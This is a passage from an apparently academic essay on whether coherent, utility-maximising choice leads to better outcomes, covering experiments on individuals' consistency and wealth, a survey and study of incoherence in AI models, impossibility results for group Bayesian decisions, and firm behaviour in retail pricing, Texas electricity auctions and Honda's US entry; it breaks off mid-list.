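To test for expected utility, researchers need choices that can reveal violations of Independence as well as circular preferences. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, built 15 menus from seven lotteries and gave them to 308 people in Britain and Germany. Each person saw every menu five times, making 75 decisions without feedback, and could avoid choosing at a small expected cost.

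In the last 15 decisions, 57.5 per cent of people made choices that fitted some strict ranking of the lotteries, and 40 per cent made choices that fitted expected utility. Both shares were nearly twice as high as in the first 15. Over all 75 decisions, about a quarter of people made choices that fitted a ranking, and about a fifth made choices that fitted expected utility. These figures for all 75 decisions allow for indifference, so a person who chose differently between the same two lotteries at different times could still be counted as consistent.

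People became more consistent and decided faster without losing any money or finding out how their lotteries had turned out. Perhaps they worked out what they wanted as they chose, or settled on a rule and stuck to it. Either way, a score from someone's first attempt at an unfamiliar task probably understates how consistent they would be after some practice. The people who learned to be consistent also did better on cognitive tests than those who didn't, so the improvement wasn't equally available to everyone.

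### Wealth in Dutch households

The best-known evidence that consistent choosers are more successful comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 25 rounds of the two-account task to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. They paid participants for one randomly chosen round, at a quarter of a euro per point.

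The average Afriat index was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12 per cent to remove a typical person's conflicts. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports an average of 0.60 for simulated people who choose at random, but with different budgets, so it is only a rough guide to how random choosers would have scored in the Dutch experiment.

People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points better than those with low incomes, more educated people scored 2.6 points better than less educated people, and young people scored 5.1 points better than old people. But in *For Love or Reward?*, an experiment on giving money to parents and strangers, neither age nor education made a difference, and about nine in ten people passed the consistency test outright.

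Choi and colleagues then compared household wealth, excluding pensions, with the consistency score of the person most involved in the household's finances. Among households with the same income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation more consistent was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The range is the same in the published version (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014).

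The main estimate, 18 per cent, is based on 517 households and is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 33 per cent. It also leaves out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, because the calculation used the logarithm of wealth. This is a weakness, since bad decisions may be one reason people end up in debt. When the researchers measured wealth in euros instead, the association was still large but slightly less certain.

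The association between wealth and consistency hardly changed after controlling for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, or how long people expected to live. Another control was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12 per cent more wealth. Controlling for test scores somewhat reduced the association between wealth and consistency but did not remove it.

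A comparison with an earlier experiment makes it harder to say what the score measures. Some panel members had taken part in that experiment, and other researchers had used it to estimate how often each person chose at random instead of by preference. Both measures were associated with greater wealth, but the correlation between them was only 0.178, so either one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. If coherence were a single trait that people carried from one decision to the next, two tests of choice under risk should agree much more closely.

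The other result is that a stricter score did not improve the prediction of wealth once the researchers had accounted for the ordinary score. The stricter score also penalises people for putting more points in the expensive account, which brings it closer to what expected utility requires. The researchers calculate it by adding to each choice its mirror image, with the accounts and their prices swapped. In the earlier example, the second choice is the mirror image of the first, so the first choice alone would lower the stricter score to 0.80. They suggest that the stricter score may just be a noisier measure of the same ability.

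More consistent people were also more likely to own their home, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of consistency. Dutch tax law strongly favours buying a house with a mortgage, so part of the difference in wealth may come from one large decision that people seldom repeat. That part would be weak evidence on whether consistency saves money in everyday life.

In 2007 the psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff found a similar result with a broader test, which combined seven decision tasks into a single measure of competence. People who scored higher reported fewer bad events that better decisions might have prevented, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and social background. Only some of the tasks test coherence, for instance by checking whether people answer the same question differently when its wording changes.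 Others test whether people are overconfident or continue with a failing plan because of what they have already spent on it. Someone could avoid both mistakes and still have preferences that fit no utility function, so we can't tell from the overall result how much coherence contributed.

### Inconsistent people who earned more

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, found the opposite association in an experiment with 881 people in Canada. Each person made 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices involving risk. The researchers valued each choice in dollars, using expected winnings for the gambles and a 5 per cent interest rate for the delays, and added up the values. The totals measure how good the choices were by that standard, not how much people were paid.

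People who were inconsistent over time averaged $213 more than those who were consistent. People the researchers classed as violating expected utility averaged $112 more than the rest. These gaps are substantial, since the highest and lowest totals differed by $1,159.

This is in large part because many of the consistent people were consistently impatient. In one set of five questions, people chose between $65 today and a sum 5, 20, 50, 100 or 200 per cent larger in a year's time. Another set offered the same payments, each delayed by a year. The table shows what three people would score on the two sets at a 5 per cent interest rate.

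| Pattern of choices | Today or in a year | In one year or in two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the earlier payment | $325 | $310 | $635 |
| Takes the earlier payment only if it comes today | $325 | $516 | $841 |
| Always waits | $542 | $516 | $1,058 |

The inconsistent person does better than the consistently impatient one, but the person who always waits is also consistent and does best. Anyone who maximised expected value at a 5 per cent interest rate would be perfectly coherent and get the highest possible total. The experiment therefore shows that coherence doesn't help much when people's preferences lead to poor results by the researchers' standard, and that teaching an impatient person to be consistent could make things worse. It doesn't show that people would gain by becoming less coherent.

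The questions also make people with extreme preferences look steadier than they are. Someone so impatient that they wouldn't wait even for 200 per cent more will take the earlier payment every time, however much their impatience varies from day to day. Someone who usually wants about 50 per cent more to wait will give different answers whenever their impatience shifts a little. The second person is less impatient, so they get a higher total but look less consistent.

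The classification of expected-utility violators has a further problem. Berg and colleagues classified 422 of the 553 violators on the basis of two choices. One was between $60 for certain and an even chance of $120 or nothing, and the other was between $60 for certain and an even chance of $80 or $40. They counted anyone who gambled on only one of these as a violator, unless other answers showed that the person was indifferent to risk.

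But a utility function can fit such choices. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $40 has 40, $60 has 50, $80 has 70 and $120 has 80. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 40 and the second 55, compared with 50 for the certain $60, so a maximiser takes the $60 in the first choice and gambles in the second. This utility curve has the same general shape as the one Friedman and Savage used to explain why people both gamble and buy insurance. Some of the people counted as violators may therefore have been maximising expected utility.

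Impatience does not explain all of the results. People who violated expected utility, as the researchers defined it, also did $93 better on the questions about time. After allowing for how much risk they took, they were still $56 ahead overall. Perhaps judging each question on its own merits helps with choices about both risk and time, though people who avoid the extremes in one may simply avoid them in the other.

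The researchers also invited 156 people back after six months to answer the same questions. They report that the typical person changed 57 or 58 of the 72 answers. This is hard to believe, because nearly all the questions had two possible answers, so people who chose by tossing a coin both times would change only about half. It would be unwise to rely on this part of the study.

Berg and colleagues also give an example from outside the laboratory. Around 500,000 American men have a vasectomy each year, and nearly one in ten later decides to have it reversed, which costs $5,000 to $15,000. A man who does both has paid twice to end up roughly where he started, much like the victim of a money pump. But he has also had some years when he didn't want children and didn't have to worry about having any. If he now wants a family, sticking to his earlier preference would be consistent but would hardly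 make him better off.

### Looking for the cost of incoherence

In 2010 Berg and Gigerenzer wrote that they knew of no study showing that people who break the axioms earn less, die younger or are less happy. They objected to the economist Richard Thaler's comparison of such people with viewers who fall for an optical illusion. We can check an illusion by measuring the lines with a ruler, but we can check someone's choices only against expected utility theory itself, unless we also measure something like health or money.

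Gigerenzer and the psychologists Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig then searched the existing research for such measurements. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* summarises their 2015 review, giving the example of a patient who reacts differently to an operation when told it has a 90 per cent success rate than when told it has a 10 per cent failure rate. According to Gigerenzer, the review's findings don't support the assumption that this kind of incoherence has bad consequences.

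The patient may have good reason to respond to the wording. A surgeon who talks about the success rate may be recommending the operation, while one who talks about failures may be hinting that it isn't worth the risk. But if the surgeon chose the words without thinking, the patient's decision depends on an accident, and at least one of the two possible decisions must be wrong by the patient's own standards. Studies of average outcomes can easily miss such mistakes, because the accidental wording leads some patients to the better decision and others to the worse one.

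Incoherent beliefs sometimes do no harm because people don't act on them. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied men's beliefs about PSA testing, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that breaking the rules of probability led to economic loss. The men's beliefs about the test's advantages and drawbacks also didn't explain whether they had taken it. If they decided in some other way, perhaps by following their doctor's advice, making their beliefs coherent would have changed very little.

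People may also protect themselves from their own inconsistency. In a study in the Philippines that Berg and colleagues describe, bank customers whose preferences were inconsistent over time were more likely to choose an account that restricted access to their savings, although it paid no extra interest. In other experiments, people who were paid to avoid inconsistent choices quickly learned to do so. An economist who compared the savings of consistent and inconsistent customers might find no difference only because the inconsistent ones had noticed the problem and adopted a rule to deal with it.

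So the review is a good reason to stop assuming that every inconsistency is harmful. It is weaker evidence that inconsistency is harmless, because few studies have measured both coherence and life outcomes, and the Dutch study, which did, found a sizeable association between the two.

### Ranking people, animals and companies

If coherence helps agents succeed, we might expect more intelligent agents to be more coherent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested this idea with an informal survey. People seem intelligent but are often inconsistent, so he doubted a common assumption about AI risk, that a superintelligent system would relentlessly pursue a single goal.

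Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entry's behaviour. He didn't tell the judges his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them.

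On average, the judges rated the more intelligent entries as less coherent. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models.

The judges gave their impressions, and nobody checked these against what the entries had done. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence in different ways. A simple creature's aims are also easier to see. As Sohl-Dickstein himself points out, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because we understand fewer of its actions. A sea anemone also has far fewer opportunities to contradict itself than a person with a job and a family. He described the survey as a pilot, which seems right.

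Even if the ranking is correct, intelligent agents don't necessarily achieve less. Suppose one agent has 10 units of ability and directs 90 per cent of them towards its goal, while another has 100 units and wastes half. The second is much less coherent but applies 50 units to its goal, compared with 9 for the first.

Choi and colleagues found that people who did better on cognitive tests were somewhat more consistent, as did Dohmen and Gerasimou. The correlation in the Dutch study was weak (0.193) but positive, whereas the judges' impressions in the survey would have suggested a negative one.

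Sohl-Dickstein, Alexander Hägele and others later measured incoherence in AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task repeatedly and calculated what share of the error came from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger this share was. Larger models were more erratic than smaller ones in some experiments but not in others. This measure differs from the Afriat index, because a model that makes the same mistake every time would count as coherent even if no sensible goal explained the mistake.

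### Coherence, ability or money

The association in the Dutch study could arise in at least three ways. Consistent choices may help people build wealth. Some general ability may make people both consistent and wealthy. Or having money may make it easier to choose consistently, perhaps because wealthier people have fewer worries or more experience of financial decisions.

The researchers' controls don't rule out general ability as the explanation. A three-question test measures ability only crudely, and the consistency score may pick up some of what the test misses. The score would then still predict wealth after the researchers controlled for the test results, even if consistency itself had no effect.

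Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In a study published in 2016, the economists Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed after payday had more money available but made no better choices about risk. This counts against the idea that a little more cash makes people's choices more consistent, although growing up with money, or having it for decades, might still do so.

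The evidence on schooling is mixed. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues studied a programme in Malawi that gave randomly selected girls a year of financial support to attend secondary school. Four years later, these girls made more consistent choices than the others, and differences in measured cognitive skills didn't account for the gap. James Banks, Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce studied England, which raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972. They gave 25 choices about risk to about 2,700 people born shortly before or after the cut-off date, and found that the extra schooling had raised people's incomes but hadn't made their choices more consistent.

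The girls in Malawi were still young when the researchers tested them, and the programme had kept some of them from dropping out. The people in England were in late middle age, so any benefit may have faded or others may have caught up. The English result also suggests that greater consistency in choices of this kind isn't why the better-educated group was richer.

To show that coherence itself makes people richer, researchers would have to make some people more coherent without teaching them anything else, and follow their savings for years. That would be difficult, since a course that taught people to compare loans consistently would probably also teach them how interest works. Practice with lotteries, as in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, avoids this problem, but it is doubtful that it would also make people manage a household budget more consistently.

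Consistency in an experiment may also be a poor guide to consistency in skilled work. Professional traders chose more consistently than students in one set of small gambles, but a skipper or nurse who has never divided points between two accounts may do it badly and still make consistent decisions at work. A more relevant score for skippers would measure how consistently they trade off fuel, time and the risk of a storm over a season of charters. Researchers could then check whether the more consistent skippers earned more or had fewer accidents than others with the same experience and boats.

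## Whether an organisation has one set of beliefs and utilities

People in a firm often disagree about what to aim for and what to expect, and combining their aims and beliefs is harder than it looks. Two skippers who own a charter company together may each have coherent credences and utilities without the company having any of its own. Economists still usually model a firm as a single agent with one aim and one view of the future.

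### Two partners who agree for opposite reasons

Suppose two partners have to decide whether their firm should launch a product. The first wants a large firm and thinks the product will probably take off. The second wants the firm to stay small and expects the product to bring in a modest income without much extra work. Both assign a utility of 0 to not launching.

| | Credence that it takes off | Value of launching if it takes off | Value of launching if it doesn't | Expected utility of launching |
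|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner | 0.8 | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| Second partner | 0.2 | −20 | +10 | +4 |
| Firm that averages | 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Both partners want the launch, but a firm that averages their credences and their utilities turns it down.

Unequal weights don't help much. If the firm gives one partner the same larger weight on both credences and utilities, it will launch only when that weight is above about 87 per cent. If the launch also lowers each partner's utility by 3.9 units whatever happens, both still expect to gain 0.1, but the weight has to be above 99.7 per cent. The gain they agree on could be smaller still, which would require an even larger weight, so a firm that never overrules its partners when they agree has to adopt the credences and utilities of one of them.

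Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They assumed that a group's credences depend only on its members' credences, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any credence its members all share, and never picks one option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's credences from a single member, whom economists call a dictator.

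Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, required only that the group's preferences obey Savage's axioms and respect unanimous preferences. If the members' credences and utilities differ enough, only a dictatorship can again meet both conditions. Even dictatorship fails if the group must also prefer an option whenever one member prefers it and the rest are indifferent, because the group is indifferent whenever its dictator is. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to groups whose preferences needn't fit a single probability function.

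It is normal for a partnership to launch whenever both partners want to, and many combinations of credences and utilities fit one such decision. But if the partners face a wide enough range of options, the only combination that can fit all the partnership's choices is one partner's own.

### Ways round the impossibility

The simplest solution is to let one partner decide. The firm then has coherent credences and utilities, because they are that partner's, but it doesn't use what the other partner knows.

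The problem also disappears if both partners have the same credence, because the firm's expected utility is then the average of theirs and can't be negative when both of theirs are positive. At a credence of 0.5, for example, each partner's expected utility is −5, so neither wants to launch. Dietrich (2021) contrasts this case, which the economist John Harsanyi worked out, with Mongin's in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*.

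The partners don't have to agree on an exact figure. The first wants to launch only if the chance of the product taking off is above two thirds, and the second only if it is below one third. Suppose each has a range of credences and supports the launch only if it looks good across the whole range. If the two ranges share even one figure, the partners can't both support the launch. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) recounts the general result that, when members have ranges of credences, a group can respect their unanimous preferences and take everyone's values into account only if at least one probability function fits every member's range.

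Partners who talk may also come to agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same credences, learn different things, and then make their new credences common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Averaging credences is a poor substitute for talking, as an example in Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. A third person wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even.

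Suppose two people each draw a ball from a large urn in which a tenth of the balls are white. Each sees only their own ball, and each reports a credence of 0.1 that the number of white balls drawn is even. The average of their credences is 0.1. But someone would report 0.1 only if they had drawn a white ball, so both balls are white and the number is certainly even. A head office that averages its managers' forecasts can make the same mistake.

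Mongin himself thinks unanimity has no special authority when people agree for opposite reasons. He calls such agreement spurious, and gives the example of a poor country where everyone favours a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some hope the bridge will bring enough trade to end the old way of life. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin doesn't think this agreement justifies an international organisation funding the bridge.

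In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that a group can average both its members' credences and their utilities if it has to respect unanimity only where members agree about the relevant probabilities. On this view, the averaging firm does nothing wrong when it rejects the launch, though its partners may leave. Mongin had considered a similar restriction and found it unsatisfactory, because the people in the urn example agreed about the probability and were still wrong.

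A coherent firm also has to learn coherently. Ordinary averaging of the partners' credences prevents this, because the result depends on whether the firm averages before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose one partner's credence that a product will take off is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5, and then a survey comes back with a result that is twice as likely if the product is going to take off as if it isn't. The firm's credence is 0.82 if it averages before taking account of the survey, and 0.81 if the partners each take account of the survey first.

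Dietrich proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a group can avoid this only by averaging utilities in the ordinary way and credences geometrically. With two equally weighted partners, the firm multiplies their odds and takes the square root. Odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the survey doubles this to 6 to 1, whether the firm combines the odds before or after updating on it. But the firm still expects −5 from the launch, because the original partners' odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 combine to even odds.

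### Attending to one target at a time

Few organisations follow any procedure like these. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, a short essay, argues that organisations are much less unified than people. Different departments form their beliefs in different ways and pursue plans that undermine each other, and an organisation's goals can change quickly when outside pressure shifts. The essay offers no data, and it may overstate how unified individuals are, since they also undermine their own plans. But if it is even roughly right, we need to explain how organisations get anything done.

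In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. Such a firm has a handful of targets, typically for production, stock, sales, market share and profit, instead of a utility function. According to Augier's *Cyert March and the Carnegie School* (2009), Cyert, March and Herbert Simon thought standard economics paid too little attention to the limits that institutions and human thinking place on decisions.

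*Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists the theory's four main ideas as quasi-resolution of conflict, uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organisational learning. Quasi-resolution means that members never agree on how much of one goal to give up for another. Each department pursues its own target, and managers deal with whichever one the firm is currently missing.

Suppose a ferry company spends $60 per passenger and can sell 80 tickets a day at $100 or 100 tickets a day at $90. The sales department has a target of 90 tickets a day, and the finance department has a target of $3,100 in daily profit. At $100 the company makes a profit of $3,200 but misses the sales target, so the managers cut the price. At $90 it makes only $3,000, so they put the price back up.

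This behaviour doesn't fit any steady preference between the two prices. Yet the company earns $3,100 a day on average, only about 3 per cent less than if it had stayed at $100. If the managers considered both targets together, they might find that a price of $95 meets both, with 90 tickets sold and $3,150 earned.

Spare resources make it easier to leave conflicts unresolved. In good years every department can meet its target and still have money for extra staff and favourite projects. Cyert and March called this surplus organisational slack, and managers cut it in bad years. A firm that had always minimised its costs would have no slack to cut. So if a firm's costs fall sharply after a bad year while wages and technology stay the same, Cyert and March's theory explains the fall better than profit maximisation does.

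To avoid uncertainty, firms prefer to react to recent results, or to arrange contracts and customs that make the future more predictable, rather than forecast distant events. Managers start searching for a solution when the firm misses a target, and they look first for one close to what they already do. Over time they learn by adjusting their targets and where they look for solutions.

A rule can predict a firm's behaviour very exactly without showing whether the firm has one set of beliefs and utilities. Cyert and March studied a department of a large store and could predict its ordinary prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost $9 would sell for $14.95. The rule was right to the penny for about 95 per cent of nearly 200 items.

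### Routines as skills

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to a person's skills in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). A swimmer can swim without being able to explain how, and a factory can build an engine although nobody there knows every step. Each worker knows one part of the job and recognises the signals to begin it, such as an order form or a half-finished part arriving at the bench. The firm keeps this knowledge mainly by using it, so a routine that nobody has practised for ten years may be lost even if the manual survives.

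On this account, many of a firm's choices are already part of its skill, as they are when a driver changes gear, so the firm doesn't list everything it could do and then choose. Having choices built in makes a routine hard to copy and to improve one piece at a time. It also makes the routine stable enough for competition to select, as Winter's earlier argument about firms requires.

Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. Over the years, workers and managers reach an understanding about who may give which orders and how much work is enough. A manager who sees a better way of doing things may leave the routine alone, because changing it could reopen old quarrels. To an outsider who overlooks this risk, the firm seems to be ignoring an easy profit.

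In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan used a laboratory experiment to study how routines form. Pairs of people played many hands of a card game in which neither could see all the cards. They became faster and more reliable, and each pair developed its own sequences of moves. They also sometimes kept to a familiar sequence when another would have been quicker. The players were strangers with no departments or past quarrels, so habit alone seems enough to produce some of the rigidity of real firms.

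### Retail chains with one price everywhere

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, estimated how much such rigidity can cost. They used sales records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 American food shops in 64 chains, and checked some results in chains of drugstores and general stores.

Shops in the same chain often serve customers with very different incomes. In the average chain, customers' income per person was about $23,100 at a shop near the bottom of the range and $41,600 at one near the top. Poorer customers are usually more sensitive to price, but within a chain, prices rose by less than half a per cent for each extra $10,000 of customers' income. Even this probably overstates the difference, because the records give the average price that customers paid each week, and poorer customers buy more on days when an item is on sale. After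 DellaVigna and Gentzkow corrected for this in one large grocer's more detailed records, hardly any relationship between income and price remained.

The most profitable price for a product depends on how much its sales fall when its price rises. If a 1 per cent price rise reduces the quantity sold by e per cent, and e is above 1, the best price is the cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). An item that costs the shop $1 should therefore sell for $1.82 where e is 2.22 and $1.55 where e is 2.81. The first price is 17 per cent higher. Shops in the same chain whose estimated values of e differed by this much had prices only 0.4 per cent apart.

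DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by setting the best price in every shop. For a chain near the top of the range, the figure was $91.6 million. These estimates depend on a simple model of demand and the assumption that costs are the same in all of a chain's shops. Measuring price sensitivity over quarters instead of weeks made the estimates somewhat smaller.

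The best evidence that chains set prices by routine comes from 114 shops that changed owners but kept the same kinds of customers and the same nearby competitors. Their prices followed those of the old chain before the sale and switched sharply to those of the new one afterwards, with some products becoming more expensive and others cheaper. Knowing who owned one of these shops would therefore have helped predict its prices more than studying its customers.

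DellaVigna and Gentzkow also talked to managers, consultants and industry analysts. One of the two explanations they heard most often was inertia. A consultant said that when computers made sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, firms had to choose between improving the timing of sales and varying prices between shops, and chose the timing. A former executive said that any new pricing method had to fit markdown budgets, gross margin targets and regional profit targets. A manager's response would be "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science". Cyert and March would have expected much the same from a firm whose departments each have their own target.

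The other explanation was that customers would resent paying different prices for the same thing. The British supermarket Asda told regulators that giving up its national pricing policy would be commercial suicide. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that this matters less than inertia. Few shoppers in Ohio know what a shop in Wisconsin charges, and varying prices would mostly mean lower prices in poorer areas. Grocery chains that sell petrol already charge different prices for it in different places.

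Chains that stood to gain more from varying their prices did so somewhat more, which suggests that changing the system has a fixed cost that small chains can't recover. Uniform prices might also soften competition, though the researchers found no sign that chains with more competitors nearby priced differently. If the main reason is softer competition or customers' resentment of varying prices, the chains could be maximising profit and the estimated loss would be wrong, whereas if it is inertia, they are forgoing profit. Managers can't easily detect a loss of 1 or 2 per cent of revenue without experimenting, and few chains had tried.

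### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Some firms come close to the optimum. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared Texas power companies' bids with the most profitable possible bids, from the market's opening in September 2001 to January 2003.

Most electricity in Texas changed hands under private contracts, and each company told the grid operator a day ahead how much it planned to generate. An auction then balanced supply and demand, for example when a day turned out hotter than expected. It worked like this:

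1. For each hour, a company submitted a schedule showing how much more or less power it would generate at each price.
2. The operator added up the schedules and found the price at which supply met demand.
3. Every company that generated extra power received that price for it. A company that cut back bought the power it still owed its customers at the same price.

Researchers seldom know a firm's costs, but here they could calculate them from each power plant's efficiency and the price of fuel, then work out the best schedule. A company with extra power to sell should ask for more than the power costs to generate. The markup should be large if the company's offer strongly affects the price, and close to zero if it doesn't.

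The table shows how much more six of the companies could have earned by taking part in the early-evening auction than by staying out, and what share of that extra amount they actually earned.

| Company | Available profit per hour | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| Denton Municipal Electric | $31 | 35% |
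| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% |

Reliant and TXU were the two largest companies in the market. Many smaller ones earned less than 20 per cent of what was available. In a separate study of the Texas market, Sioshansi and Oren also found that only the largest generators bid close to the optimum.

The small companies lost money mostly by pricing themselves out of the auction. Guadalupe could generate power for $28 a megawatt-hour, but on one evening in May 2002 it offered to generate more only if the price reached $33, and to cut back only if the price fell to $11. Since it had little influence on the price, it should have bid close to $28 for both.

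The best schedule wasn't especially hard to find. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a rule under which a company assumes its rivals will bid as they did three days earlier and chooses its best response. The rule used only information the traders already had and would have earned about 99 per cent of the available profit.

Small companies may still have had good reason not to invest in better bidding. Someone in the industry told the researchers that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Denton could never have recovered that from $31 an hour. Guadalupe's case is less clear. It missed about $2,240 in the hour the researchers studied, or roughly $580,000 a year if it could do better in only one hour each weekday, and much more if it could do better in other hours too. These auctions also handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the state's power, so a company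 could bid badly in them and still do well overall.

Experience seems to have helped less than size. In the 2008 study, companies improved by about 3 percentage points for every 100 days. At that rate, Guadalupe would have needed nearly seven years to match Reliant. Several companies said they lacked the resources to check how well they had bid, so they may have had little feedback to learn from.

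Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, returned to the market's early period and found no substantial learning. In their model, the least sophisticated firms ignore their rivals when bidding, firms one level up assume that all their rivals do this, and so on. Size was the strongest predictor of sophistication, and managers' education had a smaller effect. Because this compares different firms, it doesn't prove that a small firm would bid better if it grew, since large firms might have had good trading desks for some other reason.

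The 2019 study tested whether companies were doing more than following a routine. A nuclear plant's two-month shutdown, which everyone in the market knew about, changed how strongly each company's bids could affect the price. Only the companies rated as more sophisticated in the model adjusted their bids to account for this.

Firms elsewhere have learned more with time. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018), in *Just Starting Out*, studied a new British market in which power companies sold a service that keeps the grid's frequency steady. Over six years, prices settled at a level consistent with each firm responding in the best way to the others. Before prices settled, models in which firms learned from past prices predicted behaviour better than a model that assumed firms were already responding in the best way.

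### When one maximiser is a good description

Treating a firm as a single maximiser works best when a change pushes everyone in the firm the same way. Suppose a new tax makes the launch 5 units worse for both partners, whatever happens. Each now expects −1, so the firm won't launch, whether the partners vote, take turns or let one of them decide. An economist can predict this without knowing about their disagreement. Higher fuel costs or lower prices often affect a firm this way, since hardly anyone in it gains from selling at a loss.

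The description also has to apply to whoever makes the decision. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains were close to what profit maximisation predicts. When one chain's profit-maximising prices were 10 per cent higher than another's because its customers were less price-sensitive, its actual prices were about 8 per cent higher. When two shops in the same chain differed by that much, their actual prices differed by less than 1 per cent. So a chain behaves much like a maximiser that can set only one price across its shops, while a model in which each shop maximises its own profit fits badly.

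Uniform pricing matters for predicting how prices change when a local economy gets worse. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated the effect of a $2,000 fall in customers' incomes. If every shop set its own best price, prices would fall by about 1 per cent wherever incomes fell. With uniform prices, they would fall by about 0.3 per cent on average if incomes fell in a single state, and by only 0.04 per cent if incomes fell in a single county. Because many shops in Nevada belong to chains with shops in California, a fall in Californian incomes would reduce Nevada's prices more than an equal fall in Nevada's incomes.

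Courts can make the same mistake about who decides. In 2007, when Whole Foods wanted to buy a rival grocer, Wild Oats, a judge noted that Whole Foods charged essentially the same prices whether or not there was a Wild Oats nearby. The judge took this as evidence that the two weren't each other's main competitors. But a chain that charges the same price throughout a region would show the same pattern even if Wild Oats were its only competitor.

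A model that treats a firm as one maximiser is less reliable when a change helps some members of the firm and hurts others. If a new pricing system would raise a chain's profit but make a regional manager miss a target, whether the chain adopts it depends on how much influence that manager has. An observer could include the manager's target in the firm's utility function, but would have to know about the dispute first and might need a different function after the next reorganisation.

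An organisation's apparent utilities can also change with its leadership. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top executives who moved from one large American company to another, and found that many took their habits about acquisitions and debt with them. Utilities inferred from a company's past decisions may therefore partly reflect the preferences of an executive who has since left.

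The observer may not notice that anything has changed. Suppose the first partner has been running the firm, and retires in favour of the second just before the launch. The second partner also expects +4 from it, so the launch goes ahead. Then the first orders make it almost certain that the product will take off. Anyone relying on the first partner's utilities would predict that the firm will expand production. But the second partner never wanted a large firm, and cancels the product.

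## What a maximising account leaves out of Honda's success in America

People can easily misread a successful firm by assuming that it aimed for the results it got. Management scholars have argued for decades about whether people have misread in this way the success of Honda, the Japanese company that began selling motorcycles in America in 1959. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) reports that Honda sold 1,315 motorcycles there in 1960, 227,600 in 1965 and 441,200 in 1970. One explanation of this success makes Honda look like a maximiser of long-run profit, but the people who ran its American business explained it very differently.

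### Volume, costs and prices

In the 1970s the British government asked consultants why its own motorcycle industry was collapsing. It published their answer as the Boston Consulting Group's *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975). Between 1968 and 1974, American sales of medium and large motorcycles had more than doubled, but the British share had fallen from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. Honda alone had 43 per cent by the end. Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, summarises the consultants' explanation, which goes roughly like this:

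1. In the 1950s Japanese firms made very large numbers of small motorcycles for their own country. Even in 1960 they exported only 4 per cent of them.
2. Large volumes let them use specialised machinery, and their costs fell as they gained experience.
3. They passed the savings on in lower prices, which increased their sales and lowered their costs again.
4. They then did the same with larger motorcycles, one size after another, while the British gave up each size as it became unprofitable.

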